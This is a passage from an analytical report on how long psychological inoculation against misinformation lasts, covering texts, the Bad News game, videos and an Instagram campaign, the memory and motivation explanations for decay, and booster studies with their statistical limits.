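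Only 15% of the participants placed themselves on the political right, so the study is weak evidence about the people climate misinformation is most likely to persuade. Dropout was 24% for the ten-day test and 48% for the 30-day test. It differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, but the people who came back after a month may have been more conscientious than those who dropped out, which would make 0.281 too favorable an estimate.

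### Game and video

The *Bad News* effect began about as large as the text effect and seems to have shrunk faster. By day nine it was 0.244 and no longer significant. The study averaged 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, and only about 120 per group contributed to the nine-day comparison. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.36, but only about a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.244.

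At 29 days, Maertens and colleagues compared controls, players and boosted players in a single test and found no significant difference (*p* = .073). The Bayesian analysis was again inconclusive, since the data were less than three times as likely under no difference as under some difference. Players also took only one test after the game, while controls took all three. If practice made the controls slightly better at the task, the gap between the groups would have narrowed even without forgetting. Maertens and colleagues accepted this risk because repeated tests had changed control groups very little in earlier studies.

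Maertens and colleagues draw seemingly contradictory conclusions about video inoculation from studies with different designs. In their summary, they write that it can remain effective for a month. In their discussion, they write that the effects of the game and the video lost significance within two weeks without a booster. In Study 3, each person judged social media posts only once, either straight after the video or about two weeks later. In Study 5, everyone judged posts straight after the video and again at 29 days. The month-long effect was therefore found in people who had already practised, and Maertens and colleagues count that early test as a kind of booster when they compare the two studies.

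This is probably the main reason for the difference. Study 3 had 2,219 participants in six groups, an average of about 370 per group. If the video's effect had halved, from roughly 0.30 to 0.15, a study of that size would have had only about an even chance of finding the remaining effect statistically significant.

Maertens and colleagues estimate that the video retained 78% of its effect after 29 days, dividing the effect at 29 days (0.230) by the immediate effect (0.295). However, the immediate effect comes from all 5,703 participants who took the first test, and the later one comes from only the 2,220 who completed every later stage. Those who stayed were 53 years old on average, whereas the average age was 46 in the other two video studies, which recruited from the same panel. Even if the two samples were alike, the intervals around the effects are so wide that the video could have lost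 two thirds of its effect or none of it.

These studies cannot show which format's protection lasts longest, because the formats also differed in content. The text dealt with one specific petition, the game with six techniques and the video with one technique. Maertens and colleagues suspect that the text's effect lasted because of its content, since a specific refutation is easier to remember and its target easier to recognise. They also cite an experiment in which the effects of texts about techniques faded faster than those of games about techniques, the opposite of the order in their own studies.

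The studies also measured different outcomes. Text readers estimated a percentage after an attack, players rated the reliability of posts, and video viewers judged how manipulative posts were. An anonymous reviewer objected in the published *Peer Review File* that many nuances "are lost in the effort to find commonalities". The same reviewer argued that the video studies measured only whether people can spot manipulative wording, which true posts can contain too.

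The ranking depends on the measure used. The tested video viewers had the highest retention ratio, at 78% against 38% for the text, but the text had a slightly larger effect left at 29 days, at 0.281 against 0.230. An agency choosing between them would care more about the remaining effect, provided that the two outcomes mattered equally to it.

### The shape of the curve

Anyone who plans a campaign has to guess what happens between the tests and after the last one, and that depends on the shape of the decline. Maertens and colleagues compare it to an exponential forgetting curve, by which they mean that most of the loss comes early. In the strict sense, exponential decay means that an effect loses the same fraction of what is left every day:

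$$d(t) = d(0)\,e^{-kt}$$

where $t$ is the number of days and $k$ sets the speed. The first two results of the text study are enough to work out $k$:

$$k = \frac{\ln(0.739/0.384)}{8} \approx 0.082$$

At this rate, the effect halves every eight and a half days. It would be 0.07 after 29 days, but Maertens and colleagues measured an effect four times as large.

A power curve slows down more. The fraction lost each day gets smaller as time goes on, so that old protection fades more slowly than fresh protection:

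$$d(t) = d(0)\,(1+t)^{-b}$$

The 1 makes the formula equal $d(0)$ on the day of the inoculation. The same two results give $b \approx 0.298$, and the curve predicts 0.27 at day 29, close to the measured 0.281.

| Day | Measured effect | Constant-rate exponential | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| 2 | – | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| 29 | 0.281 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
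| 90 | – | 0.00 | 0.19 |

These two curves are this report's own calculations from the published effect sizes, not results published by Maertens and colleagues. The curves would be easy to overinterpret.

Both curves pass exactly through the first two measurements, which ignores the error in them. The exponential curve's prediction of 0.07 for day 29 is just below that day's interval, which begins at 0.094. But the earlier measurements also have wide intervals, so a slightly different exponential fits all three. For example, an effect that started at 0.69 and shrank by 4% a day would be 0.50 at day eight and 0.21 at day 29, and all three values lie inside the published intervals. The data somewhat favour a decline that slows down, but they do not rule out a constant rate.

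The power curve's near-perfect prediction is partly luck, because it depends on counting time in days. With hours, the same formula predicts 0.33. The effect could also drop to about 0.28 and stay there, for instance if some people learn the lesson for good and everyone else forgets it within a week. Three measurements are too few to distinguish these possibilities. Even the simple retention ratio at day 29 (38%) could be anywhere from about 13% to 67%, given the uncertainty in both effect sizes.

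More tests in the first month would not help much, because after two days the two curves in the table differ by only about 0.1. Telling them apart would take well over 1,500 people per group. A test at three months would be more useful. At that point the power curve predicts an effect of 0.19, the 4% exponential predicts 0.02, and a floor predicts 0.28. A study with about 435 people per group at the final test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19. It couldn't distinguish the power curve from a floor, but it could show whether a constant rate of decay is badly wrong.

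The curve is also weak evidence about McGuire's rise, although Maertens and colleagues argue that their results point to rapid early loss instead. Nobody in the text study took a test between day zero and day eight, so the study would have missed a rise on day two followed by a steep fall. The petition was also the attack that the text had refuted, and protection against familiar counterarguments did not rise in McGuire's experiment. Capewell and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence against a rise. Participants judged posts that the lesson had not covered, and after 48 hours, video viewers who had taken no earlier test did no better than the control group.

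### A different test day for each person

A study can avoid gaps in the curve by spreading its tests over every day of the month. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, did this for *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about four techniques of vaccine misinformation, including fake expertise and emotional storytelling. People played either *Bad Vaxx* or Tetris, and each took one test on a random day from zero to 30. They saw 12 invented social media posts in the test, each in either a manipulative or a neutral version.

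The researchers grouped the days into three blocks. The effect averaged 0.756 over days 0 to 10, about 0.28 over days 11 to 20 and about 0.31 over days 21 to 30, and only the first average was significant. The effect seems to drop steeply and then level off, as it did in the text study.

The estimates are far too imprecise to confirm it. The interval for the first block runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so it is compatible with no drop. The researchers recruited 8,525 people and kept 3,805 in the final sample, but the reported statistics imply that the comparison for the first block used only about 46 of them. The researchers had predicted that the effect would fall more between the first two blocks than between the last two, and they count the prediction as confirmed. But they compared the point estimates and did not report a test of whether the two changes differed.

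They also conclude that the effect lasts for up to ten days. An average over days zero to ten can't show that, because a very strong effect on the first day and none on the tenth could produce the same average. Two features of the study may also have made the game's effect look more durable than it would be in ordinary use. The game ended with a practice exercise in which players judged headlines and received feedback, which works much like an early test. The researchers also excluded players who entered the wrong password after the game, which can leave a more careful group to compare with the controls, as with the finishers and quitters in the earlier example.

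### Five months on Instagram

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest-lasting effect of a single short inoculation. The researchers used Instagram ads to show a 19-second video to 375,597 users in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34. The video warned them about emotional manipulation and used an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, some users saw a two-answer poll in their feed that asked which manipulation technique a made-up headline was using.

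In the group that had watched the video, 59.6% chose the right answer, compared with 38.2% in the control group, a gap of 21 percentage points (interval 15 to 28). When the researchers ran the poll again five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, a gap of 22 points (interval 15 to 30). The video's effect did not seem to have faded.

There are good reasons to doubt that the video caused all of this. If it did, it far outperformed everything in the previous studies. An earlier randomised campaign on YouTube, with similar but longer videos, raised recognition by only about 5% to 10% within a day.

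Instagram does not let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers used birth months instead, with people born in April, July and October as the control group. Birth month is a good substitute because it should have almost nothing to do with skill at spotting manipulation. But in the other group, the researchers polled only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of the users the advertisement reached. They applied no such filter to the controls, so the study compares people who choose to sit through a video about manipulation with a broad sample of people their age.

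Self-selection matters even more for estimating how long protection lasts than for estimating the size of the initial effect. People who choose to watch such videos may already have been better at spotting manipulation, and they would still be better five months later. We would therefore expect the gap to remain stable, as it did, if much of it existed before the video.

The study's click rates also suggest that people who watch advertisements are more likely to click on them. The poll came with a link to a page about inoculation, and 0.31% of advertisement views in the video group led to a click, compared with 0.11% in the control group. The researchers take this as a sign that the video made people curious. Five months later, the rates were 0.27% and 0.10%. A general tendency to watch and click on advertisements seems a more likely explanation for that nearly threefold difference than curiosity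 lasting five months after a 19-second video.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the poll. It had one question with two options, so a fair number of correct answers were guesses. The control group scored below chance in the first poll, which suggests that something about the question drew people to the wrong answer. Fewer than 1% of the users reached in either group answered the first poll. At the follow-up, 432 people from the control group answered but only 244 from the video group, and the researchers note that those 244 may have been the more motivated viewers. They could not tell whether anyone had answered both polls, though they think this unlikely. The study therefore compares each group's answers at two points in time and does not follow individuals.

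The researchers could have addressed this by polling everyone the campaign targeted, whether or not they watched, and comparing birth months. They decided against it because the effect would have been very hard to detect, and a rough calculation supports this. If the video really raised recognition by 21 points in the 12% who watched half of it, and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain among all the users it reached would be about 2.6 points. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 5,500 responses per group, compared with 403 in the first poll.

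The study does show that an advertiser can deliver inoculation cheaply in a real feed, at $8.25 per thousand views, and poll people months later. Part of the gap may also be a lasting effect. The researchers suggest that a lesson about one technique is easier to remember than a lesson about six, which would fit the modest loss in the video study with early testing. But despite its much longer follow-up, the study deserves less weight than the randomised experiments as an estimate of how long protection lasts.

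### Whether a month is long

Summaries for practitioners tend to give a range. In their consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden and colleagues write that inoculation makes misinformation seem less reliable for at least a week, and for up to three months or more when people receive brief reminders. The three-month figure matches the 13-week *Bad News* experiment, in which the only reminders were the tests. Without any reminder, the evidence best supports a more modest conclusion, that a text refuting one specific claim can still have a small effect after a month. The evidence for games and videos is too imprecise to show whether their effects last that long.

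Maertens and colleagues called this "long-term resistance" in the title of their 2025 paper, a phrase that one anonymous reviewer had disputed before publication. In the *Peer Review File*, the reviewer called it "not fair, to put it mildly", because nobody would describe a vaccine shown to work for 30 days as effective in the long run. The reviewer also wanted to replace the word "inoculation" with "providing information" or "gaming", partly out of worry that if the public heard that psychological inoculation wears off within weeks, some people might conclude that childhood vaccinations do too.

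The authors replied that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds "long-term", and pointed to a paper in the same journal that had used the term for a three-day experiment. They proposed that in this field it should mean longer than a week. They also argued that the "inoculation" metaphor refers to the procedure of exposing people to a weakened and refuted example, not to how well or how long it works. They added that some real vaccines need frequent renewal, and that some people were being invited for a seventh dose against COVID-19.

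The defence of "inoculation" is convincing, because the word has referred to a specific method since the 1960s and "providing information" could equally describe a leaflet. The defence of "long-term" is weaker. Memory researchers use the term for a kind of memory, but most readers of a title about resistance to misinformation will take it to mean that the protection lasts a long time, and an election campaign alone can last many months. The authors kept the title but added a passage saying that psychological inoculation generally protects people less than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner. The reviewer accepted this.

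In the same reply, the authors predicted that someone who received more than five psychological boosters would very likely stay protected for many months, but no participant in their five studies received more than one.

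## Finding out why protection fades: memory and motivation

The text about the climate petition lost almost half its effect in eight days. People may have forgotten what it taught them, or they may have remembered it well but no longer cared enough to use it. Restoring the protection requires knowing which happened, because a booster would have to repeat the lesson if people forgot it, or give them a reason to be on guard if they stopped caring.

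### Threat and counterarguing

The older explanation is that threat motivates people to defend their beliefs. According to *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021), people who feel threatened keep thinking about the issue, and they think of and answer further objections. They also talk about it more with others, which strengthens their resistance. On this view, the message motivates people and gives them an example to follow, and they build much of the defence themselves.

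Compton and Ivanov (2012), in *Untangling threat during inoculation theory–conferred resistance*, found that both an explicit warning and counterarguments with their refutations produce threat, though the warning may produce most of it.

If this explanation is right, protection should fade as the motivation wears off, and a new warning should restore protection in anyone who still remembers enough to argue back. Protection should also extend to arguments that the message never mentioned, because people have been preparing their own answers.

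The evidence that threat produces resistance is mixed. Researchers did not measure threat consistently until the late 1980s. Compton reports that inoculation seems to need some threat but that more threat does not bring more resistance, which suggests a threshold. *The Role of Threat and Counterarguing in Therapeutic Inoculation* re-examined an experiment in which inoculation had worked even on people who started out neutral or opposed to the position it defended. Only people who already agreed with the position showed raised threat and counterarguing, so something else probably explains why inoculation worked on the others.

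### Memory of the lesson

The communication researcher Michael Pfau spent several years looking for another explanation, besides counterarguing, for how inoculation works. *Attitude accessibility as an alternative explanation for how inoculation confers resistance* (Pfau, Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues, 2003) followed 333 people over 36 days and found that inoculation works partly by making an attitude come to mind more readily, which strengthens it. *The traditional explanation for resistance* (Pfau, Compton and colleagues, 2004) compared this route with counterarguing in 443 people over 54 days. The two routes were distinct but overlapped, and threat played a part in both.

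Pfau, Ivanov and colleagues (2005), in *Inoculation and mental processing*, described a person's memory of an issue as an associative network, in which ideas are nodes and thinking of one idea can bring linked ideas to mind. Someone who has read about the climate petition might see the word "petition" and think of "Spice Girls", then "fake signatures". In a four-phase experiment with 298 people, inoculation added nodes and links to these networks, and these changes later contributed to resistance, as did threat and counterarguing.

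In a pure memory account, protection depends only on what people remember of the lesson. If so, people who remember more should resist manipulation better, protection should fade about as fast as memory of the lesson, and repeating the content should restore protection even if nobody feels threatened.

In a signed review of the 2025 booster paper, published in the *Peer Review File*, the inoculation researcher John Banas pointed out that Pfau did not hold this pure version. Banas argued that the 2005 paper treated memory as an addition to threat, not a competitor. Maertens and colleagues accepted the correction but maintained that memory matters more than threat for how long an inoculation lasts.

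That claim is at the centre of the memory-motivation model, which Maertens first proposed in a doctoral thesis, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022). In this model, motivated people take in more of the lesson and remember it better. After that, how long the protection lasts depends mainly on memory. A warning should therefore help most while people are learning, and a warning alone, weeks later, should do little.

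Feeling threatened may not help people remember a refutation. In *Out of fright, out of mind*, Newman, Yee and colleagues (2021) showed people faces paired with descriptions of personality, followed by a signal about whether each description was true. People had worse memory for negated descriptions when they were expecting something unpleasant. Inoculation also requires people to remember that a claim is false. But the mild unease caused by a text about petitions is very different from looming danger, so this finding is only a reason to test the link between threat and memory before building on it.

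### How the 2025 studies measured memory and motivation

Maertens and colleagues wrote a 12-question test for each inoculation. The text version had eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the messages dealt with false petitions, and four multiple-choice questions, such as what the messages were about. If all four multiple-choice questions had five options, like the published example, someone who guessed every answer would score about 4.8. Participants in the text study averaged 7.54.

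To measure motivation, they asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with three statements: that thinking about misinformation motivates them to resist it, that they feel ready to argue against manipulative headlines, and that thinking about misinformation makes them want to defend their attitudes against deceptive news.

The motivation scale was more consistent than the recall test. Cronbach's alpha, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the answers to a test's questions correlate, was 0.90 for motivation in the text study and 0.57 for recall. Researchers often want at least 0.7. A low alpha is partly to be expected in a test of separate facts, since someone can remember the petition and forget the topic of the next paragraph, but it also means the score contains a lot of noise.

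Noise hides relationships. If a measure has reliability $r_{xx}$, its correlation with an outcome shrinks from the true value to roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}}$$

Suppose memory and motivation each had a true correlation of 0.40 with resistance. With the reliabilities from the text study, and ignoring noise in the outcome itself, memory would appear to correlate at 0.30 and motivation at 0.38. The poor recall test therefore makes memory look less important than it is relative to motivation, so if memory still has the stronger correlation, unreliable measurement of memory and motivation cannot explain why.

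A scale can be consistent without measuring the right thing. Banas, who helped develop the motivation scale, asked how to improve it. Maertens and colleagues replied that it needed little improvement, but that dropping the first of its three statements, the only one that mentions being motivated, would make it even more consistent. The statement about feeling ready to argue sounds more like a measure of confidence, which a person could have without wanting to argue.

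### What the analyses found

Maertens and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of an inoculation into the part that comes from changing another variable, such as memory, and the part that remains. They also used dominance analysis, which compares predictors by how much each one improves the prediction of people's resistance, alone and in combination with the others.

| | Alpha, recall | Alpha, motivation | Mediation result |
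|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Study 1) | 0.57 | 0.90 | Memory and motivation both predicted resistance, and the inoculation worked partly through them |
| Game (Study 2) | 0.66 | 0.81 | The inoculation worked through memory. Motivation predicted memory but not resistance |
| Video (Study 5) | 0.57 | 0.81 | Memory and motivation together accounted for the effect ("full mediation") |

Memory was the strongest predictor in all three formats. Banas noted that motivation was the second strongest in several of the studies. The game study fits the memory-motivation model best, since motivation seemed to matter there only through its effect on memory.

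In its usual sense, "full mediation" means only that no statistically significant effect remained after accounting for memory and motivation, which does not rule out one too small for the study to detect.

### Why the analyses don't settle the matter

The main weakness of the mediation evidence is that the researchers randomly assigned who received an inoculation, but not who remembered it. There is good evidence that inoculation improves memory of the lesson, but this is almost inevitable, because people who never saw the lesson can only guess at questions about it. The more interesting claim, that remembering the lesson makes people more resistant, is based on a correlation.

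This invented example shows how a mediation analysis could mislead. Half the viewers of a video pay close attention and the other half look at their phones. Later, the attentive viewers recall 9 of 12 facts about the video and rate the reliability of false posts at 2.4, while the others recall 6 facts and rate them at 3.0. A mediation analysis would estimate that each recalled fact lowers the rating by 0.2 points. But the attentive viewers may have learned the facts and, separately, learned to spot manipulative wording. If so, teaching the others three more facts would not improve their ratings.

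General ability could produce the same pattern, and so could effort on the day of the test, since someone who rushes through a survey will probably do badly on both the recall questions and the posts. Researchers can use a test before the inoculation to adjust for ability that people already had, but not to measure how closely someone followed the lesson.

Another problem with the text study is that its lesson contained the figure people later had to estimate, so we would expect recall to predict the result. The game and video studies are more informative because people had to judge posts they had not seen in the lesson.

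### Whether motivation had a fair chance

Twenty-nine days after the text, motivation was about the same in people who had received no inoculation, one inoculation or two. The data were about 45 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did (about 29 times in the game study). Any protection the text still gave after 29 days probably didn't come from a difference in motivation.

Motivation may still have contributed to the fading. The threat account predicts that motivation will wear off, so any boost from the inoculation may have been gone a month later. To find out, researchers would have to show how much the inoculation raised motivation at first and whether protection fell as motivation did. They would need the same evidence for memory. An analysis of who resists best on a given day explains differences between people on that day, but it may not explain why average protection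 has fallen since the week before.

Motivation was also fairly high, averaging 5.20 out of 7 in the text study, 5.19 in the game study and 4.85 in the video study. If Compton is right that threat works like a threshold, most participants may have been past it before their study began. Motivation could then be essential and still not explain the differences between participants, because most of them already had enough of it.

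Taking the tests may itself have motivated people to be vigilant. A person paid to rate ten posts for manipulation will look for it, even if they would care little about it at home. Nobody asks them to look for it in an ordinary social media feed, so a loss of vigilance might matter much more there. The 2025 studies are therefore good evidence about what people can still do when asked, but weaker evidence about why they might stop doing it unprompted.

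Researchers also disagree about which kind of threat to measure. The three statements measure motivational threat, the feeling of being spurred to resist, while older scales measure apprehensive threat, which is closer to worry. Compton describes a 2017 study by Banas and Richards that favoured the motivational kind, and Maertens and colleagues followed it. But Amazeen, Krishna and Su (2026), in *Apprehensive or Motivational Threat?*, found that apprehensive threat was crucial to resistance and motivational threat had no influence. Their representative sample of 1,150 US adults saw disinformation about COVID-19 and genetically modified organisms. If that result holds up, Maertens and colleagues compared memory with the wrong kind of threat. They did collect ratings of apprehensive threat, but only as an exploratory measure.

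An experiment that raised motivation alone would avoid the limits of correlational evidence. The video study included a booster meant to do this, but it failed to raise motivation. Banas doubted that a purely emotional warning could have worked, because motivated people still need some content to think through. Maertens and colleagues agreed and added the point to their paper. The threat account has always combined a warning with arguments, so the booster's failure is little evidence for or against it.

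Banas also asked how memory could explain protection against attacks that differ from the lesson. Maertens and colleagues answered that memory predicted resistance even when people watched a video and then judged written posts, and that people can evidently apply what they remember in new situations. Their answer restates the finding more than it explains it. Remembering that a video changed "serious accident" to "horrific accident" is not enough to judge a headline about vaccines. People need to have grasped a general idea or learned a skill, which they might keep after they forget the video.

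### Protection without remembering the video

PERIL, a research lab at American University that studies extremism, reported such a result in 2026. Its *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* describes two randomised studies of short videos. The first involved 2,394 US adults. Some watched a video about Holocaust distortion that taught them to recognise manufactured doubt, the tactic of raising misleading questions to undermine settled facts. The others watched nothing. Everyone then tried to spot the tactic in a post unrelated to antisemitism, and the same people took further tests about two weeks and four and a half weeks later.

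| Recognised the tactic | Straight after | About 2 weeks | About 4½ weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched a video | 72% | 72% | 75% |
| Watched nothing | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 29 | 14 | 12 |

About four and a half weeks after watching the video, 57% of viewers could no longer recall it. As a group, they still recognised the tactic better than people who had never seen the video. PERIL concludes that inoculation does not depend on remembering the video, and that the skill lasts longer than the memory of it.

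The gap shrank by more than half, which counts as decay, but the viewers may not have forgotten anything. Their scores stayed flat, while the people who had watched nothing improved by 20 percentage points. Those people may have learned part of the lesson from the first test, by working out what the researchers were looking for. Alternatively, the later posts may have been easier. The viewers should then have improved too, so their flat scores would mean they had forgotten some of what they learned.

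PERIL's claim about the 57% of viewers who forgot the video is harder to assess, because the brief does not give their score and the claim would be true whether they scored 64% or 73%. If they scored 64%, barely above the 63% scored by people who had watched nothing, the viewers who remembered the video must have scored about 90% to bring the average to 75%. Memory would then account for nearly all of the remaining protection. If they scored 73%, the others scored about 78%, and remembering the video would hardly matter.

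The comparison is not randomised either, since viewers were not assigned to forget. People who forget a video were probably paying less attention to begin with, so one would expect them to do worse than average even without forgetting, which in one respect makes the result more impressive. But they had also practised on two earlier tests before the last one, so the testing effect may partly explain why their skill survived.

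The source is PERIL's own summary, produced with a partner organisation, and it includes no confidence intervals or dropout figures. It suggests that people can benefit from a video they don't recall, but it cannot show how large that benefit is.

### Remembering an event and keeping what it taught

Memory research makes PERIL's result less surprising. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but can't remember when they learned it. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the memory of particular events, from general knowledge and skills, both of which can survive without it.

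The best-known demonstration involved Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing it only in a mirror, which is awkward at first. He improved over three days of practice, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before.

However, watching a 45-second video is not much like practicing for three days. Viewers who forget the video but still spot manufactured doubt have more likely kept a piece of general knowledge, such as "people sometimes ask questions just to make a fact look shaky", than a skill like the one Molaison learned. The *Bad News* game is closer to skill training because players use each technique themselves.

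This distinction also removes much of the apparent conflict between PERIL and Maertens and colleagues. PERIL tested whether viewers could recall the video, while the 12-question tests mostly covered the lesson's content. Someone who remembered only the general idea could fail PERIL's question and still answer many of the test questions correctly, or at least guess well. Both results fit a memory account in which remembering the general idea protects people, whether or not they remember the occasion.

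The game study's results are harder to reconcile with the view that remembering the lesson is enough. After 29 days, players who had received no booster still scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than controls on the recall test, a fairly large difference. Yet the study found no significant difference in how the two groups rated false posts. It had so few players that it could have missed a modest effect, but players may also have remembered much of the game and stopped applying it.

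Maertens and colleagues also tried to examine associative networks, using a task modelled on Pfau's. In their first video study, participants could write down up to nine concepts related to the video's theme, but they wrote fewer than two on average, which is too few to show much about how ideas are linked.

### Lost, crowded out or out of reach

Even if forgetting is the cause, it can happen in several ways. The memory may weaken with time. Other memories, especially similar ones, may interfere with it. Or the memory may be intact, but nothing brings it to mind when it is needed.

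In a classic experiment from 1924, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach had two students learn lists of nonsense syllables and recall them after some hours of either sleep or ordinary waking life. The students remembered far more after sleeping, although just as much time had passed. This suggests that what people do after learning matters, and not only how long ago they learned it. (Sleep may also strengthen memories, so the experiment is not proof of interference.)

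After an inoculation, people keep encountering similar material. Someone who has read that a petition is fake may then hear five other arguments about climate science, some of them valid. Maertens and colleagues asked participants about this, for instance whether they had heard conflicting arguments about climate change in the previous two weeks. The answers are a useful start but difficult to interpret, because people who follow the climate debate hear more of these arguments and also know more about the subject. A better test would randomly assign some people to read conflicting arguments between the inoculation and the test, and others to read about something unrelated. If both groups waited equally long and the first lost more protection, interference from the conflicting arguments would be a large part of the explanation.

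The best way to restore protection depends on why it fades. If time is the cause, giving boosters at regular intervals makes sense. If interference is the cause, people may lose protection fastest in the middle of an election campaign, when they need it most, and boosters at fixed intervals would be poorly timed. If people only fail to think of the lesson, a brief cue at the right moment could do more than repeating the whole lesson.

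### An experiment that could decide

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change motivation and memory directly, shortly before the test. They could randomly assign people to read the petition text or do the word-sorting task, then wait 30 days without testing anyone. Just before the misleading petition, each person would see one of four short messages:

- a text on an unrelated topic
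- a warning that someone may try to mislead them, with no information about how
- a request to think back to what they did in the first session
- the original refutation, with no warning

The people who did the word-sorting task are an essential comparison group because a warning or a refutation might help anybody. To distinguish between the explanations, we need to see whether a message helps inoculated people more than it helps this group.

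| If protection faded because ... | the result should be that ... |
|---|---|
| motivation wore off | the warning helps inoculated people more than controls |
| the lesson no longer comes to mind | the request to think back helps inoculated people more than controls |
| the lesson is gone | only the refutation helps, and it brings controls up to the level of inoculated people |

This design also addresses Banas's objection to a warning without content, because inoculated people would already have content to think through if they still remembered it. The warning must not mention petitions, or it would also act as a reminder.

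The text's effect size fell by about 0.46 in a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a message that restores half of that loss in inoculated people, beyond its effect on controls, the experiment would need about 600 people in each of the eight groups, or 4,800 in all. If 48% dropped out, as in the original text study, researchers would have to recruit about 9,200. That is feasible, since the five studies in the 2025 paper had more participants in total.

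A further comparison would test the memory-motivation model's account of learning. On the first day, some people would receive the refutation with a warning and others would receive it without one. If the model is right, the warned group will remember more of the refutation a month later and resist manipulation better for that reason. If they resist better but remember no more, motivation must work in some other way.

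A different experiment could test whether people need to recall the lesson or only to have learned something from it. After watching a video, half the viewers would answer questions about its content, and the other half would practise judging new posts. A month later, the first group should remember the video better. If the second group nevertheless judged posts better, recall of the video is unlikely to be what protects people, and the correlation between recall and resistance in the 2025 studies would need another explanation.

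## Choosing and timing a booster

No experiment has yet established why protection fades, so anyone planning a booster has to choose one without knowing exactly what it needs to fix. Researchers have tried or proposed at least seven kinds, and each suits a different possible cause.

| Booster | Why it might help |
|---|---|
| The original message again | It replaces whatever people have forgotten, and nobody has to design anything new |
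| A new exercise on the same techniques | People practise on fresh material and may find it less boring |
| A reminder of the content | It spends all its time on the lesson |
| A reminder of the threat | It may put people back on guard if they still remember how to argue back |
| A quiz | Recalling a lesson strengthens the memory of it |
| Conversation with others | Explaining a lesson is a form of practice, and friends cost nothing |
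| Exposure to attacks | People get to use their defences, much as a vaccinated body does when it meets the real virus |

The arguments for a threat reminder and for conversation both come from the threat account, while most of the others concern memory. In *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022) trace both thinking and talking to perceived threat, so a new warning a few weeks later might prompt both again.

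Much of the published evidence for boosters looks weaker when boosted people are compared with those who received only the first inoculation, rather than with those who were never inoculated.

### Repeating the text

Maertens and colleagues had some participants reread the climate petition text about eight days after they first read it. At day 29, the effect compared with controls was 0.475 for people who had read the text twice and 0.281 for those who had read it once. Those who read it twice also remembered the lesson better, answering about 1.35 more of the 12 recall questions correctly, but they were no more motivated.

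Boosted readers had an advantage of 0.194 over single-dose readers, or nearly four points on the 100-point consensus scale. The 95% interval runs from 0.015 to 0.373, which excludes zero, yet Maertens and colleagues report the difference as nonsignificant (*p* = .085) because they corrected for comparing three groups with one another. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one of them looks significant by chance. Without the correction, *p* would be about .03, but the correction is reasonable because they had not planned this comparison in advance. Their Bayesian analysis was also inconclusive, with the data about 1.5 times as likely if the second reading had no effect as if it had one.

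The test had about 230 people per group, too few to reliably detect a benefit of this size. A study needs roughly 420 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.194.

It helps to express the gain as a share of what people had lost:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{d_{\text{boosted}} - d_{\text{single}}}{d(0) - d_{\text{single}}} = \frac{0.475 - 0.281}{0.739 - 0.281} \approx 0.42$$

The second reading restored about 42% of the lost protection, but the true share could be as low as 3% or as high as 81%. That range treats the size of the loss as exactly known, so the full uncertainty is wider.

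### A shorter game

Maertens and colleagues worked with the makers of *Bad News* on a five-minute booster. Players chose three techniques they wanted to revise and used them in a new chapter. At day 29, they answered about one more recall question correctly than people who had played only the original game (*d* = 0.538). The three-way comparison at day 29, which included the boosted players, found no significant difference in ratings of false posts.

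With about 110 people per group, the study was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.38 or larger, so the booster may have helped a little. But in their discussion, Maertens and colleagues cite this study when they list new exercises on the same techniques among the boosters that "were shown to be effective", although it showed only that the exercise improved recall, not that it improved resistance.

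### Three video boosters

The video study is the most informative, because it compared several boosters directly. Everyone watched a second video about nine days after the first. For those who had seen the inoculation video, it was one of the following:

- an unrelated video, so that these people had only a single dose
- the same inoculation video again
- a threat video, which used emotional music to warn about manipulative content but explained nothing about how it works
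- a memory video, which explained the technique again without the music or the warning

| Second video | Discernment at day 29, compared with controls (*d*) | Gain over a single dose (*d*) | Extra recall questions right, compared with a single dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.230 | – | – |
| Threat | 0.258 | 0.03 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Same video again | 0.250 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Memory | 0.440 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

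All three boosted groups were significantly better than the controls at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, as Maertens and colleagues had predicted. But the group that had no booster was also significantly better than the controls, so this doesn't show that any of the boosters worked.

The gains over a single dose are differences between published effects. A rough calculation from the same figures gives the memory video an advantage of between about 0.07 and 0.35, with *p* around .003, or around .03 after correcting for comparing five groups. The repeated video's advantage is between −0.12 and 0.15. So the memory video probably worked, but the other two boosters may have had no effect.

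The University of Oxford announced these results by saying that "psychological booster shots" can significantly enhance long-term resistance to misinformation. Only one of the five boosters in the text, game and video studies did so.

Maertens and colleagues also write that the memory video led to "100% retention of the original effect size". The division that gave 78% for a single dose gives 149% for the memory video, so they seem to have capped the figure at 100%.

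The uncapped number is more transparent but no easier to interpret. It could mean that two lessons and a test taught people more than one lesson did, which would be additional learning rather than retention. It could also reflect dropout, which makes the 78% hard to trust too. The share-restored formula is no better here, because the single-dose group had apparently lost only 0.065, and dividing by such a small and uncertain loss gives a restoration of over 300%.

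### Better recall without better judgement

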